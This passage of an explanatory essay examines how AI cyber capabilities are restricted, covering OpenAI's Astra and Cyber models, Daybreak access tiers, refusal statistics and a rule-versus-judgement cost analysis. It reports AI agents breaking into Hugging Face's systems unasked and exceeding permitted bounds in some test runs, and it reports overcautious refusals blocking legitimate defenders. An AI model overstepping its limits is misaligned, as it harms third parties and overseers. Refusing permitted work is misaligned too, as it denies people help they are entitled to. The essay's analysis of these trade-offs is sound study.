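Ratings like these don't show how many people switch to another assistant or give up on a task. To estimate $r$, researchers would have to follow the same people across several tools and find out whether they eventually got the help they wanted.

### Restricted cyber capability in 2026

Restricting an assistant is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same help. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Attackers use exploits to break in, but defenders may need them to prove that a suspected flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and check that a repair works.

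When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version would review code and repair flaws but not write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had full access to its cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

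OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the reasons for the restriction. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a single file. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in which OpenAI tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker might still get some help from the model itself, although OpenAI has other safeguards around it.

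*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes a later test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The test simulated an attack on a company network with no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. However, a setup error started the models further inside the network than the researchers had intended. A real attacker would also have to get in, avoid detection and get past the model's safeguards.

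Defenders' losses are harder to document. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. OpenAI measured how often its models went along with requests for advanced cyber work:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
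| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. This barely changed how often the model responded to advanced requests, because it had learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a separate model to comply with them, partly because security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests. The percentages measure how often a model responded, whether or not the response was correct.

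Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps and an early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. His statement, which OpenAI chose to publish, doesn't separate the benefit of fewer refusals from that of a better model.

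The same problem affects the most striking result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports on GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra cyber training that OpenAI released to selected Red customers in November. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. A Firefox engineer said it had helped Mozilla deliver fixes to millions of users. Most of the people who benefit from such work never use the model, so $b$ has to include them. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also outperformed Astra on tasks Astra didn't refuse, so lifting Astra's restrictions wouldn't necessarily have let public users find all 81 flaws.

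OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intends in the long run. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and then continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a model can become more capable and less useful at once. In a test with recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions. According to Infobae, the company acknowledges that they limit some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks. A defender who judged the new model by its capability score would expect it to be more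 useful for those tasks.

### Who gets the restricted capability

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's help page listed these levels of access:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
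| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but, with rare exceptions, not from either Astra model. In September, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber capabilities through Blue after giving them to the first testers. Nearly three months later, it had done so only for organisations that also had Red approval.

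In the cost test, a large company with Red approval has an $r$ close to 1, though the time it spends applying lowers it. A skilled volunteer doing the same work may have an $r$ close to 0. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile on average even if people with few other sources of help lose the most from it.

OpenAI has tried to reach some of them indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build OpenAI's models into security products for their own customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Both measures would raise $r$ without giving attackers direct access. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since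 Fortune reports that it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

Vetting customers doesn't prevent harm that a model causes against its user's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation without being asked to. In tests without safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its permitted bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When a model does this, even an honest defender's request counts toward the harmful share $q$. A developer can reduce that part of $q$ by training the model to stay within its task, and then has less reason to restrict it.

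### Rules and judgement

A developer also has to decide how an assistant recognises the requests it should refuse. The developer can give the assistant a fixed rule, such as "never write a working exploit", or train it to weigh the likely harm and benefit of each request.

A fixed rule is easier to predict. A security team that knows the rule can arrange other help before an emergency, much as players in the assembly-line game did better when a short, reliable rule described the AI's mistakes. But a rule fails in cases its writers didn't foresee. A hospital under attack may need an exploit within the hour to test its repair, and the rule blocks the request however strong the reasons.

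An assistant that uses judgement can allow for such a case, but it makes other mistakes. It may refuse a request but accept it in different words, and attackers can search for the wording that works. Which method is better depends on how bad the worst mistakes are.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit and 10 of them are attackers. A fixed rule refuses everyone. An assistant that uses judgement refuses 8 of the attackers and 99 of the 990 legitimate users. If legitimate users recover 30% of the benefit elsewhere, the results are:

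| Harm per attacker | Net gain from the fixed rule | Net gain from judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times the benefit | −193$b$ | +331$b$ |
| 1,000 times the benefit | +9,307$b$ | +7,931$b$ |

The fixed rule stops two more attackers but refuses 891 more legitimate users. With these numbers, it is the better choice only if an attacker would do more than about 312 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good.

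This supports a mixture of absolute rules for a few extreme harms and judgement for everything else. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes roughly that approach, with a short list of absolute prohibitions but generally favouring judgement over strict rules. It treats unhelpfulness as a real downside and instructs the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, then choose the best response to the whole group. This is an informal version of the cost test, with the model estimating $q$, $h$ and $b$.

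However good its judgement, an assistant can't tell from a request whether the sender owns the system he wants to test. Daybreak checks people's identity and purpose in advance, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the conversation. OpenAI also uses account information to make the model stricter. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two colleagues who type the same question may therefore get different answers, and the one who gets a refusal may wrongly conclude that the model never helps with such questions.

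OpenAI treats age in a similar way. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, contains principles for teenagers, which the company turns into stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and dangerous activities. The limits apply to anyone OpenAI believes may be under 18. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, that adult loses access to legitimate help, even when the model applies the limits as intended.
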